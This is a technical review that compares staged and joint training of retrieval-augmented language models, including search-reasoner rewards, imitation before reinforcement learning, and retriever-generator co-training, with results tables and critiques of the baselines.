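A reasoner can earn R1-Searcher's first-stage reward with a useless query. *Beyond Outcome Reward*, by Wang and colleagues, describes a two-stage system called DeSA ("decoupling search and answering") with a stricter first-stage reward. This reward is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved passages and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoner's final answer. The second stage rewards only exact matches between the final answer and the correct one.

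Their case for training in stages begins with the faults of a three-billion-parameter reasoner trained only on exact match. In 23.4% of its trajectories, it didn't search, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one. It retrieved the answer in 43% of these faulty trajectories and answered correctly in 20%, compared with 64% and 52% of the others.

This gap probably overstates the damage these faults do, because a hard question can cause both a repeated query and a wrong answer. The faults also explain only part of the problem, since two-thirds of the trajectories that failed to retrieve the answer had none of them. For a seven-billion-parameter reasoner, the share was four-fifths.

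Wang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and largely copied the Search-R1 set-up, including its training questions, retriever and three passages per lookup. On the smaller model, they also ran the most important control here, a single training stage that rewards retrieval and exact match together with equal weights. The table gives exact match in percent, and its last row is calculated from the others.

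| Test set | Outcome reward only | Both rewards mixed | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 39.7 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| TriviaQA | 56.5 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| PopQA | 39.1 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 34.8 | 35.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.0 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| MuSiQue | 12.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Bamboogle | 23.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Average | 33.6 | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| Average without Bamboogle | 35.3 | 35.7 | 36.6 |

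About half of the 2.7-point gain in the full average comes from adding the retrieval reward and about half from putting it first. But the average gives the tiny Bamboogle set the same weight as each of the others. The two-stage model got about 14 more Bamboogle questions right than the outcome-only model, which accounts for about 60% of the gain.

Without Bamboogle, the extra reward adds 0.4 points and the order adds 0.9. The six larger sets contain over 50,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.9 points. Random variation between training runs could explain it, because each score comes from a single run.

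Leaving out Bamboogle also changes the comparison between model sizes. On the seven-billion-parameter model, two-stage training raised the full average from 39.6% to 41.8%, slightly less than the gain on the smaller model. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from staging. On the six larger sets, however, the bigger model gained 2.7 points and the smaller one 1.3, which suggests, if anything, that the bigger model benefits more. They ran the mixed control only on the smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the bigger model's gain comes from the order of training.

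#### What each stage taught

Wang and colleagues also measured the smaller model's searching after each stage. These percentages cover all the test questions together.

| | Faulty trajectories | Answer retrieved | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| Two stages, after the first | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| Two stages, after the second | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

The second stage gave no reward for searching, yet faulty trajectories fell by half and retrieval improved slightly. An outcome reward can evidently teach a reasoner to search better if it starts from a decent level. This fits the previous section's argument about sparse rewards better than the claim that outcome rewards don't reach the search steps.

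DeSA's retrieval reward is itself fairly sparse on multi-hop questions. For the Citibank question, a reasoner that finds the year 1812 earns nothing until a passage mentions James Madison, while one that searches for a list of all US presidents earns the full reward without finding out when the bank was founded. The reward also doesn't discourage extra searches, and Wang and colleagues describe the first-stage model's searching as slightly exhaustive.

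#### Stopping the first stage in time

The first-stage reward does not depend on the final answer, so it does not preserve the reasoner's ability to give one, which is why exact match collapsed soon after step 50 in Wang and colleagues' run. To find the best point to switch, they started the second stage from steps 50, 100 and 200. The later starts needed much more training to recover and were less stable. They advise tracking exact match during the first stage and returning to the last model saved before it drops.

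The staged schedule thus depends on a well-chosen setting, and Wang and colleagues tried several values. For the mixed run, they report only equal weights. A different weighting, or one that shifts gradually from retrieval to answers, might close the gap of about one point.

The choice of first-stage reward matters about as much as the order. Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives. Rewarding the share of retrieved passages that contain the answer gave a final average of 35.4%. Keeping the original reward but deducting 0.2 from any trajectory with a fault gave 34.7%, slightly below the 35.0% of the mixed run. The deduction reduced faults, which appeared in only 5.1% of trajectories after the first stage, but the reasoner found fewer answers during training.

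#### A weak baseline

The outcome-only scores in the DeSA comparison match those Jin and colleagues published for the same model to the third decimal on every test set, so they almost certainly come from the same run. The 1.4-point gain from adding the retrieval reward therefore comes from comparing training runs by two different groups. The comparison between the mixed and two-stage schedules doesn't have this problem.

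Lin and colleagues later trained the same three-billion-parameter model on the outcome reward alone, as a baseline for AdaSearch. They also used GRPO, the E5 retriever, the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot and three passages per lookup. Their run averaged 38.1%, 4.5 points above the baseline in the DeSA comparison and 1.8 points above DeSA's two-stage result. They used different software and a smaller training set of 8,192 questions, half of them chosen because the untrained model could usually answer them from memory.

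That run shows that ordinary choices about data and training can change an outcome-only reasoner's performance by more than the gain Wang and colleagues report. It doesn't test staging, since two stages might have improved the results too.

The DeSA paper gives a total of 1,005 training steps but doesn't state whether the compared schedules had equal training. It also doesn't repeat training runs or test the stages in reverse order. The reverse order would probably do badly, because training would end on the reward that lets answering get worse. A more useful control would give the outcome-only run the extra steps that DeSA uses for its first stage.

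### Adding a retrieval reward without stages

Jin and colleagues tested a retrieval reward in single-stage training and mostly found that it didn't help. With the format reward already in place, they trained Qwen2.5 base models with and without the retrieval reward.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
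| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

They also varied the size of the retrieval reward on the seven-billion-parameter model with PPO, and larger values did more harm. They think the outcome reward is enough, because finding the right passage already makes a correct answer more likely. They suspect the retrieval reward pulls the reasoner away from the search strategy it would otherwise learn.

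Wang and colleagues' mixed run did better than their outcome-only baseline. The two groups rewarded different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The next table shows what an attempt in the correct format earns under each scheme, with Jin and colleagues' values for the smaller model.

| Attempt | DeSA, first stage | DeSA, second stage | Wang and colleagues' mixed run | Jin and colleagues |
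|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the answer, answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't retrieve it, answers correctly | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retrieves it, answers wrongly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't retrieve it, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Jin and colleagues give a reward of 0.1 for retrieval only when the answer is wrong, so a correct guess from memory receives the same reward as a correct answer with evidence. Wang and colleagues' mixed reward gives the correct guess half as much, which encourages the reasoner to search even when it is confident of the answer.

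The retrieval reward has a larger effect under GRPO than its size suggests. If all five attempts at a question are wrong and only one retrieves the answer, the rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The successful search gets an advantage of (0.3 − 0.22) ÷ 0.04 = +2 and the others get −0.5, the same advantages as if the rewards had been 1 and four zeros. On questions the reasoner can't yet answer, the retrieval reward therefore determines the advantages entirely.

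PPO doesn't rescale rewards within a group, so the 0.1 stays small, yet PPO had the largest loss, 4.9 points. If the retrieval reward had caused that loss, the loss with GRPO should have been at least as large. An unlucky training run could reasonably explain that one result instead, although the smaller losses on the larger model suggest that the reward doesn't help much either.

*R3-RAG* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite rule. A language model scores each lookup's documents from 0 to 1 for relevance to the question. Relevant documents add to the reward if the final answer is correct and reduce it if the answer is wrong, which stops the reasoner from earning reward for searching alone. Removing this part of the reward lowered average accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, as judged by a language model, from 46.6% to 45.2%. The reasoner had already learned to search in an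 imitation stage before the reward applied.

These results don't clearly show that a retrieval reward needs its own stage. Combining it with the outcome reward helped by 1.4 points in two studies and usually hurt in the third. The size of the effect seems to depend on exactly what the model is rewarded for, and no study compares different rewards and different orders in one experiment.

### Learning to solve before learning when to search

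A reasoner trained to search may search too often. Lin and colleagues tested the published seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, including the 28% it could answer from memory. Unnecessary searches take time and money, and they expose the reasoner to unreliable documents. AdaSearch is meant to teach the reasoner when to rely on its memory.

Its first stage teaches problem solving. For each training question, the reasoner makes ten attempts from memory and five with the search engine, under two different prompts. The reward is exact match, and GRPO compares each attempt only with others made under the same prompt. The trained reasoner then answers every question several times from memory, and a program labels each question "yes" if at least half the answers are right and "no" otherwise.

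The second stage trains the reasoner to decide whether it has enough knowledge to answer. It reasons first, then writes "yes" or "no", and receives a reward of 1 if this matches the label. When a user asks a question, the reasoner makes this decision first and then answers using the corresponding prompt.

Lin and colleagues compared this with a joint version that trains all the skills in one run, using labels from the reasoner's latest attempts to answer from memory. Another single-stage version gives a bonus of 0.5 for correctly choosing whether to search, using labels from the untrained model. The decision score is an F1 for spotting questions that don't need a search, so a reasoner that always searches scores zero.

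| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: exact match | Qwen2.5-3B: decision F1 | Llama-3.2-3B: exact match | Llama-3.2-3B: decision F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only, nearly always searches | 38.1 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| Single stage with a decision bonus | 34.1 | 51.3 | 36.6 | 55.8 |
| All skills at once | 35.2 | 51.3 | 37.7 | 58.6 |
| Two stages | 36.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 60.6 |

The two-stage version scored higher than the joint one on both models, by 0.8 and 1.3 points of exact match and by 2.7 and 2.0 points of decision F1. It was less accurate than a reasoner that always searches. With the Qwen model, its exact match was 2.1 points lower, but it made 1.08 searches per question instead of 1.64.

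This is also the fairest comparison of schedules in this section. The two-stage version makes 15 attempts per question in each of six passes through the data, then five attempts per question in each of six more passes. If the joint version uses the same group sizes, as its description suggests, it makes 20 attempts per question in each of six passes, so both versions make 120 attempts per question in total.

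The differences are still small compared with the noise. Lin and colleagues sampled answers from one trained model per main method, using three random seeds. The two-stage Qwen model averaged 35.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 36.0% when it always picks the most probable token. Changing how the model picks tokens therefore moved the score by 0.8 points, which equals its entire lead over the joint version. The lead in decision F1 is safer, since that score varied by only 0.5. Sampling from one trained model doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

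AdaSearch has a better reason for its order than DeSA does. Whether a question needs a search depends on what the reasoner can do without one, and the first stage changes that. After training on the outcome reward without search, the Qwen model's accuracy from memory was 23.1%, up from 19.1%. If the reasoner learned when to search first, some of the labels used to teach it would be wrong by the time it had learned to solve problems. Lin and colleagues suspect that this held back the version with the decision bonus, because its labels came from the untrained model. They don't report a run in the reverse order.

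They also warn that comparisons with other groups' methods can depend heavily on how long and how fast each method trains. IKEA, an earlier system with a similar aim, scored 32.3% exact match and a decision F1 of 12.4 when they trained it with the IKEA paper's settings, and 35.3% and 47.6 when they used their own.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

An imitation stage is another way to deal with a reasoner that never searches. Determining whether this stage is worth adding before reinforcement learning requires comparing imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and the two in sequence.

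Song and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning but didn't combine them. For imitation, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate trajectories and kept 4,768 good ones, of which 4,268 included a search. The imitation-trained models scored about ten points lower than models trained with R1-Searcher's two reward stages. However, the two methods used different amounts of training. Reinforcement learning used 8,148 questions with 16 attempts at each, while imitation used three passes through its examples.

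One of their examples asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for who that king was, found William IV, and then searched for the date of his death. The imitation-trained model had learned to write a query, but it wrongly decided from memory that the king was George III and searched only for the date of his death. Song and colleagues found more generally that the imitation-trained model tended to search at the wrong time or for the wrong thing.

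R3-RAG shows what reinforcement learning adds after imitation. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, to write 51,254 trajectories for questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For each question they sampled several trajectories and kept a concise one that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these trajectories, then ran PPO on 8,192 further HotpotQA questions. PPO raised average accuracy over the three test sets by 4.6 points for both models.

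The improvement was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 7.3 points for the Llama model and 9.2 for the Qwen model, although the PPO stage used no questions from that set. So the second stage taught something more general than how to answer HotpotQA questions. On MuSiQue, however, the Qwen model's exact match fell from 21.9% to 21.4%, while its accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

R3-RAG also did better than ReSearch, which was trained by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. With the same retriever, the Qwen version of R3-RAG averaged 54.8%, and the better of two ReSearch models of the same size averaged 50.4%. The systems also differ in their training questions and rewards, so the 4.4-point difference can't be attributed to the imitation stage.

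*AceSearcher*, by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, provides all three parts of the comparison. It trains one language model for two roles. As the decomposer, the model splits the question into sub-questions, which can include placeholders for earlier answers. For the Citibank question, it might write "When was Citibank founded?" and "Who was US president in #1?" As the solver, it answers each sub-question from retrieved passages and then gives the final answer. This is a restricted kind of interleaving, since the second query uses the first answer but the plan is fixed in advance.

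The imitation stage uses 180,000 examples of reading passages, splitting questions and reasoning step by step. The second stage samples several decompositions of each question and several solutions for each decomposition. It then picks a better output g⁺ and a worse one g⁻, judged by the final answers they lead to, and minimises

−log σ( β × [ log( p(g⁺) ÷ p_ref(g⁺) ) − log( p(g⁻) ÷ p_ref(g⁻) ) ] )

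Here p is the model in training, p_ref is the model at the start of the round, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model reacts. The loss falls as the better output becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Xu and colleagues run two rounds and draw new samples for each.

The next table shows the results. Each row uses its own test sets and scoring method, so results are comparable only within a row. AceSearcher uses four test sets of multi-hop questions and two of claims to fact-check.

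| Study and model | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1 | 60.6 | – |
| Song and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 58.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | – | 53.8 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | – | 52.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2 | 47.6 | 59.6 |

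Reinforcement learning alone is about ten points better than imitation in Song and colleagues' experiments and nearly nine points worse in AceSearcher. The difference in data probably explains much of this disagreement. Song and colleagues had few examples, which came from a model no larger than the one being trained. AceSearcher used almost 40 times as many, drawn from curated datasets that include worked decompositions.

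AceSearcher's second stage also explores less than R1-Searcher's reinforcement learning. It gathers its samples in two large batches and discards a pair if both outputs earn the same reward. A model that hasn't learned to split questions will often fail in every sample, leaving it no pairs to learn from.

Removing a stage from AceSearcher also removes that stage's data and computing time. The 12-point gap between the full system and the version without imitation therefore reflects the 180,000 extra examples as well as the presence of a first stage. A fair test of order would need a run that mixes the imitation examples into reinforcement learning from the start.

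Leaving out imitation lowered exact match from 53.9% to 33.5% on the four sets of multi-hop questions, but it raised scores on the two fact-checking sets, from 68.3% to 74.7% on HOVER and from 73.8% to 76.8% on ExFEVER. A claim has only a few possible verdicts, so even an untrained model is often right, and the reward is rarely zero for every attempt. If imitation helps mainly by making successes less rare, it should matter less on such tasks. The imitation examples may also have taught habits that don't suit fact-checking.

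Another comparison by Xu and colleagues separates imitation from learning by contrast more cleanly. They started from the same imitation-trained model, which scored 56.2%, and tried two methods for the second stage. RAFT, which fine-tunes the model only on its own best outputs, raised the score to 56.5%. Their own method, which also uses the model's failures, raised it to 59.6%. More imitation added almost nothing at that point, and the gain came from training on the failures as well.

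For AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues tried imitation in the second stage, after reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the reasoner to output the "yes" or "no" label. On Qwen, this gave slightly better answers than their normal second stage (37.0% against 36.0%) but worse decisions (an F1 of 51.1 against 54.0). On Llama, both were worse. The fine-tuned version gives its label without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

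Imitation seems to work better when the reasoner doesn't have to react to search results. Zhong, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Retrieve*, fine-tuned a small model to imitate how DeepSeek-R1 splits a complex query into parts and adds an interpretation to each. They collected 3,403 real queries for this, and the small model matched or exceeded its teacher. The small model sends all the sub-queries to the retriever independently, so it never has to base a query on what the last one found, which is where Song and colleagues' imitation-trained model went wrong.

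The imitation stage can be much smaller than the ones in R3-RAG and AceSearcher. With only 2,000 examples, about 1% of the full set, AceSearcher matched Search-R1 and Search-o1, and it overtook them after the second stage. R1-Searcher used 350 questions in its search-first stage. If the first stage mainly needs to get the reasoner to produce some successful searches, a small one may be enough, and DeSA's collapse after step 50 is a reason to keep it short.

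## Experiments on training retriever and language model for a single lookup

To test whether the retriever and language model should learn in turn, researchers need a trainable retriever. The cleanest experiments use systems that search once, with the user's question as the query. Because the language model reads the retrieved passages and writes the answer but never writes a query, the retriever receives the same queries under every training schedule, which makes the schedules easier to compare.

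### What earlier systems trained and what they froze

Guu and colleagues trained REALM in stages. They first trained the retriever on ORQA's task of matching a sentence to the text it came from, and initialized the answering model from BERT, a general language encoder. They then trained both parts together for 200,000 steps to fill in names and dates removed from text. In the last stage, they trained the query encoder and the answering model on questions and answers, with the passage encoder frozen and the index built only once.

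To see which part had gained from the joint stage, they reset one or both parts to their earlier state and then ran the last stage as usual. Exact match on NQ was 38.2% with no reset, 37.4% with the answering model reset, 35.3% with the retriever reset, and 31.3% with both reset. A retriever from joint training could therefore work with a reset answering model with a loss of only 0.8 points. Blanking out random tokens instead of names and dates lowered the score much more than resetting the answering model did, to 32.3%.

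Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG and skipped the joint pre-training. They started with Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, which had already been trained on labelled passages, and BART, a general language model with 400 million parameters. They trained the query encoder and BART together on questions and answers, and got strong results while keeping the passage encoder and its index frozen.

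RAG comes in two versions, which later experiments reuse. Here x is the question, z a passage, and yᵢ the i-th token of the correct answer:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) = Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Sequence uses the marginal likelihood, conditioning the whole answer on one passage at a time, while RAG-Token lets each token draw on a different passage. Suppose the retriever gives two passages equal weight. One passage gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the second token 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Like REALM's objective, both can train the retriever without labelled passages.

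*Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering* (2021) made RAG's passage encoder trainable as well. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, also trained the whole retriever, starting in pre-training, and worked out what the index refreshes cost relative to the rest of training:

extra computation = (N × P_R) ÷ (4 × B × K × P_L × R)

N is the number of passages in the index, P_R and P_L are the sizes of the retriever and the language model, B is the number of examples per step, K is the number of passages per example, and R is the number of steps between refreshes. The language model was about 25 times the size of the retriever. With 37 million passages, 64 examples per step, 20 passages per example and a refresh every 1,000 steps, the extra computation is 37,000,000 ÷ (100 × 64 × 20 × 1,000), or about 30%.

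Izacard and colleagues also froze the retriever during either pre-training or fine-tuning. The scores below are averages over NQ, a fact-checking set and a dialogue set, after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples per task.

| When the retriever learned | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (query encoder) | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Pre-training only | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Both, with only the query encoder in fine-tuning | 45.7 | 51.0 |
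| Both, with the whole retriever in fine-tuning | 44.1 | 51.7 |

After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, a retriever that had been frozen until then did as well as one trained alongside the language model from the start. With 64 examples, joint pre-training improved results by 3.5 points under the training objective Izacard and colleagues adopted, but by only 0.8 to 1.5 points under three others. They believe that pre-training mainly teaches the language model to use retrieved documents.

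Developers can often use the strongest language models only through an interface that doesn't let them change the parameters. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained only the retriever. The researchers cut 800,000 stretches of text in half and used the first half as a query. For each of the 20 retrieved documents, they measured the probability that Curie, a frozen GPT-3 model, assigned to the second half when given that document. They then trained the retriever to score documents higher when they made the second half more probable.

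They tested this retriever with a different model, OpenAI's Codex. On NQ, Codex scored 40.6% without retrieval, 44.7% with the original retriever and 45.5% with the trained one. The gain from training is small, but it suggests that a trained retriever can help a language model it wasn't trained with. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) also trains only the retriever, because joint training takes a lot of compute and often requires access to both models' parameters.

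In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the retriever and the language model separately. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter language model Llama on 20 datasets, mostly with retrieved passages in the prompt, so that it would learn to use good passages and ignore bad ones. They trained the query encoder of a dense retriever, DRAGON+, with REPLUG's method. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average score over ten test sets was 53.8 with neither part trained, 54.4 with only the retriever trained, 53.9 with only the language model trained, and 54.6 with both trained.

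Training the language model helps much more without the worked examples. With no examples and the original retriever, it raised the average over six of the test sets from 44.3 to 51.0. Training the passage encoder along with the query encoder lowered the average. Over nine test sets, the average was 57.4 with the original retriever, 57.8 after training only the query encoder on plain text, and 55.8 after training both encoders on the same text.

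*RA-DIT* also includes a brief trial of alternating training. The researchers retrained the retriever using the tuned language model's preferences, or retrained the language model on the tuned retriever's passages, for one or two rounds. They report no further gain but give no scores. RA-DIT did beat Atlas by 60.9 to 56.8 on eight tasks after training on 64 examples of each. However, RA-DIT's language model had about six times as many parameters, so this result isn't evidence that separate training works better than joint training.

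### Independent, two-phase and joint training compared

Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the schedules against each other. They built four pipelines by pairing one of two small retrievers (MiniLM, with 23 million parameters, or MPNet, with 109 million) with one of two answering models (Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B). Each pipeline retrieved five passages from a Wikipedia collection of 29.9 million. They compared three schedules:

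- Independent training teaches the retriever from questions with labelled passages. Separately, it trains the answering model on passages from the original retriever. The two trained parts meet only at the end.
- Two-phase training uses the RAG-Token objective throughout. It trains the answering model first, with the retriever frozen, and then trains the retriever with the answering model frozen.
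- Joint training updates both parts at once, with either RAG-Token or RAG-Sequence.

The table gives averages over the four pipelines. Exact match and recall@5 are percentages, and the hours are for a machine with eight A10 GPUs.

| Training | HotpotQA: exact match | HotpotQA: recall@5 | HotpotQA: hours | PopQA: exact match | PopQA: recall@5 | PopQA: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
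| Retriever only, with labels | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Answering model only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Independent | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Joint, RAG-Sequence | 29.1 | 24.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 | 7.9 |
| Joint, RAG-Token | 29.5 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 8.0 |

Lawton and colleagues conclude that all three schedules work about equally well. Each raised scores by about 19 points on HotpotQA and 28 or 29 on PopQA, and the final scores were within one point of each other on each dataset. Two-phase training did best on HotpotQA and joint training did best on PopQA. F1 scores were similarly close.

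Most of the gain came from training the answering model, and some of that gain probably came from learning to answer briefly. Training the answering model alone raised HotpotQA scores from about 5% to about 27% for the two Mistral pipelines, and from about 15% to about 30% for the two Llama pipelines. The retriever hadn't changed, so better retrieval can't explain the increase. An untrained model that gives the right name in a long sentence fails exact match, and training can fix that without teaching the model to use the passages any better.

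Because the scores are so close, Lawton and colleagues base their recommendations on compute and the available data. Independent training takes the least compute but requires labelled passages. Without labels, they recommend joint training if good learning rates (the sizes of the update steps) are already known, and two-phase training otherwise.

#### What the hours include

Two-phase training took 24% longer than joint RAG-Token training on HotpotQA and 18% longer on PopQA. For the individual pipelines on HotpotQA, the paper lists 35 to 39 hours for two-phase training and 46 to 53 for joint training, but the two-phase times cover only the second phase. They average 37.2 hours, and adding the average of 23.8 hours for training the answering model alone gives the 61.0 hours in the main comparison. The PopQA times add up in the same way, with 2.9 hours for the first phase and 6.5 for the second.

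The second phase trains only a small retriever, but it is slow because the system has to run the much larger answering model on passages to find out which ones help. Training the same retrievers from labels took 3.5 hours.

Two-phase training becomes the faster option when the search for learning rates is included. Lawton and colleagues tried nine rates, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Two-phase training allows a separate search for each phase, which takes 9 + 9 = 18 runs, or about 550 hours per pipeline on HotpotQA. Trying every pair of rates in joint training would take 9 × 9 = 81 runs, or about 4,000 hours.

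#### How far the tie can be trusted

To avoid that computation, Lawton and colleagues reused the learning rates they had found for two-phase training in the joint runs. Those rates may not suit joint training, because the retriever starts out learning from an untrained answering model, whereas in the second phase of two-phase training it learns from one that has finished training.

They also chose the rates by validation score, and the published results are validation scores too. The two-phase result is therefore the best of several attempts, while joint training had one attempt with borrowed settings. Joint training still tied, so it might win if its settings were tuned too.

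Each phase lasted one epoch, or one pass through the training questions. Both schedules trained the retriever and the language model for one pass each, but two-phase training went through the questions twice in total. A longer joint run might not have helped much, since validation loss levelled off well before the end of joint training in the one pipeline whose progress the paper plots. The paper didn't test training the retriever first or giving each part more than one turn.

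The results for individual pipelines are less consistent than the averages. Two-phase training beat both joint methods in all four pipelines on HotpotQA, by 0.2 to 3.0 points, but lost to joint RAG-Token training in three of the four on PopQA. With MiniLM and Llama on HotpotQA, joint training scored 30.0% with RAG-Token and 27.8% with RAG-Sequence, although both runs used the same models and learning rates. That 2.2-point gap is larger than any difference between the schedules' averages. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could account for all the differences between schedules.

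The experiment also avoided two of the three problems with joint training that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists. Lawton and colleagues kept the stored passage embeddings fixed, so the index didn't need refreshing, and they started with ready-made retrievers, which avoided the instability caused by a poorly prepared retriever. The remaining problem is that only the top few documents provide a training signal.

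*The Virtuous Cycle* (2026), a survey, argues that training the retriever and language model independently leaves them poorly coordinated, because each is trained for a different goal. In this experiment, any loss from this was at most a point, and independent training took at most about half as long as joint training. But independent training used labelled passages and the other schedules didn't, so the labels may have made up for weaker coordination. A fairer test would use the labels in every schedule.

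Other single-lookup comparisons found larger effects. In Basu and colleagues' experiments, the best schedule depended on the objective, and ShiftRAG did best when the retriever was trained first. Together, these results don't favour any one schedule for single-lookup systems in general.

### Reranker and answering model as cooperating agents

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, 2026) trains a reranker and an answering model together, with a shared reward. The system, CoRAG, is unrelated to the chain-of-retrieval system of the same name. The reranker picks a passage, the answering model (Llama-3-8B) writes an answer, and the reward is 1 if the output contains the reference answer. The answering model learns from this reward through GRPO.

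The reranker needs a score for each passage. For every passage it has picked for a question, the system records l, the share of attempts that led to a correct answer. It then labels the passage "good" with probability

p = α + (1 − 2α) × l

where α is between 0 and 0.5. If α is 0.1, a passage that led to correct answers three times out of four gets the label with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. The randomness allows for the uncertainty in a short record. For each pair of a good and a bad passage, the reranker then minimises

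max(0, score of the bad passage − score of the good passage + 1)

which is zero once the good passage leads by at least one point. Such records are sparse early on, so Llama also labels passages as useful or not to help the reranker get started.

Song, Long and Chang trained the system only on PopQA and then swapped its parts for the original ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer.

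| Reranker | Answering model | PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.8 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 49.7 |
| Trained alone | Original | 66.2 | 62.7 | 75.6 | 49.4 |
| Original | Trained alone | 66.5 | 63.4 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Jointly trained | Original | 66.3 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Original | Jointly trained | 70.1 | 69.8 | 80.8 | 56.1 |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.0 | 58.3 |

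The jointly trained answering model scored 3.6 to 6.4 points higher than the one trained alone, even when paired with the original reranker. One possible reason is that an improving reranker supplies better passages during training, so more attempts earn a reward. If so, training the reranker first and then freezing it might work just as well. Song, Long and Chang didn't test that schedule, nor did they combine the two separately trained parts. They also don't state whether the answering model trained alone had the same amount of training. The results therefore show an advantage for joint training over training one part, but not over training both in stages.

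The reranker gained little from the joint run. When paired with the original answering model, it changed the scores by less than a point in either direction. Song, Long and Chang suspect that the answering model learned to answer well despite poor rankings, which left the reranker with less pressure to improve. In a separate test on NQ, shuffling the passages lowered their answering model's score by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the answering model in InstructRAG, an earlier system. With a shared reward, one part can make up for the other's weakness and so slow its learning.

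### How much the two parts depend on each other

In the earlier toy example, the order mattered because the best change to one part depended on the state of the other. We can roughly check for such dependence in real systems by adding the gains from improving each part alone and comparing the sum with the gain from improving both. The table gives this comparison in percentage points (for RA-DIT, points of its average score). For REALM and the cooperative system, "alone" means that one part came from the joint run and the other was in its original state.

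| Experiment | Retriever or reranker alone | Answering model alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guu and colleagues, NQ | +6.1 | +4.0 | +10.1 | +6.9 |
| *RA-DIT*, ten test sets | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Lawton and colleagues, HotpotQA, independent | +0.8 | +18.1 | +18.9 | +19.0 |
| Lawton and colleagues, PopQA, independent | +5.6 | +19.5 | +25.1 | +28.0 |
| Song, Long and Chang, PopQA | +0.4 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +5.4 |
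| Song, Long and Chang, NQ | −0.8 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +9.3 |

In RA-DIT and on HotpotQA, the gains from training the retriever and the language model add up, which fits the finding that the schedule made little difference there. In REALM, the gains overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than their sum. On PopQA, Lawton and colleagues gain about three points more from training both parts than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because better passages help more once the answering model can use them. A staged schedule can still make progress despite this dependence, since improving either part helps at every point.

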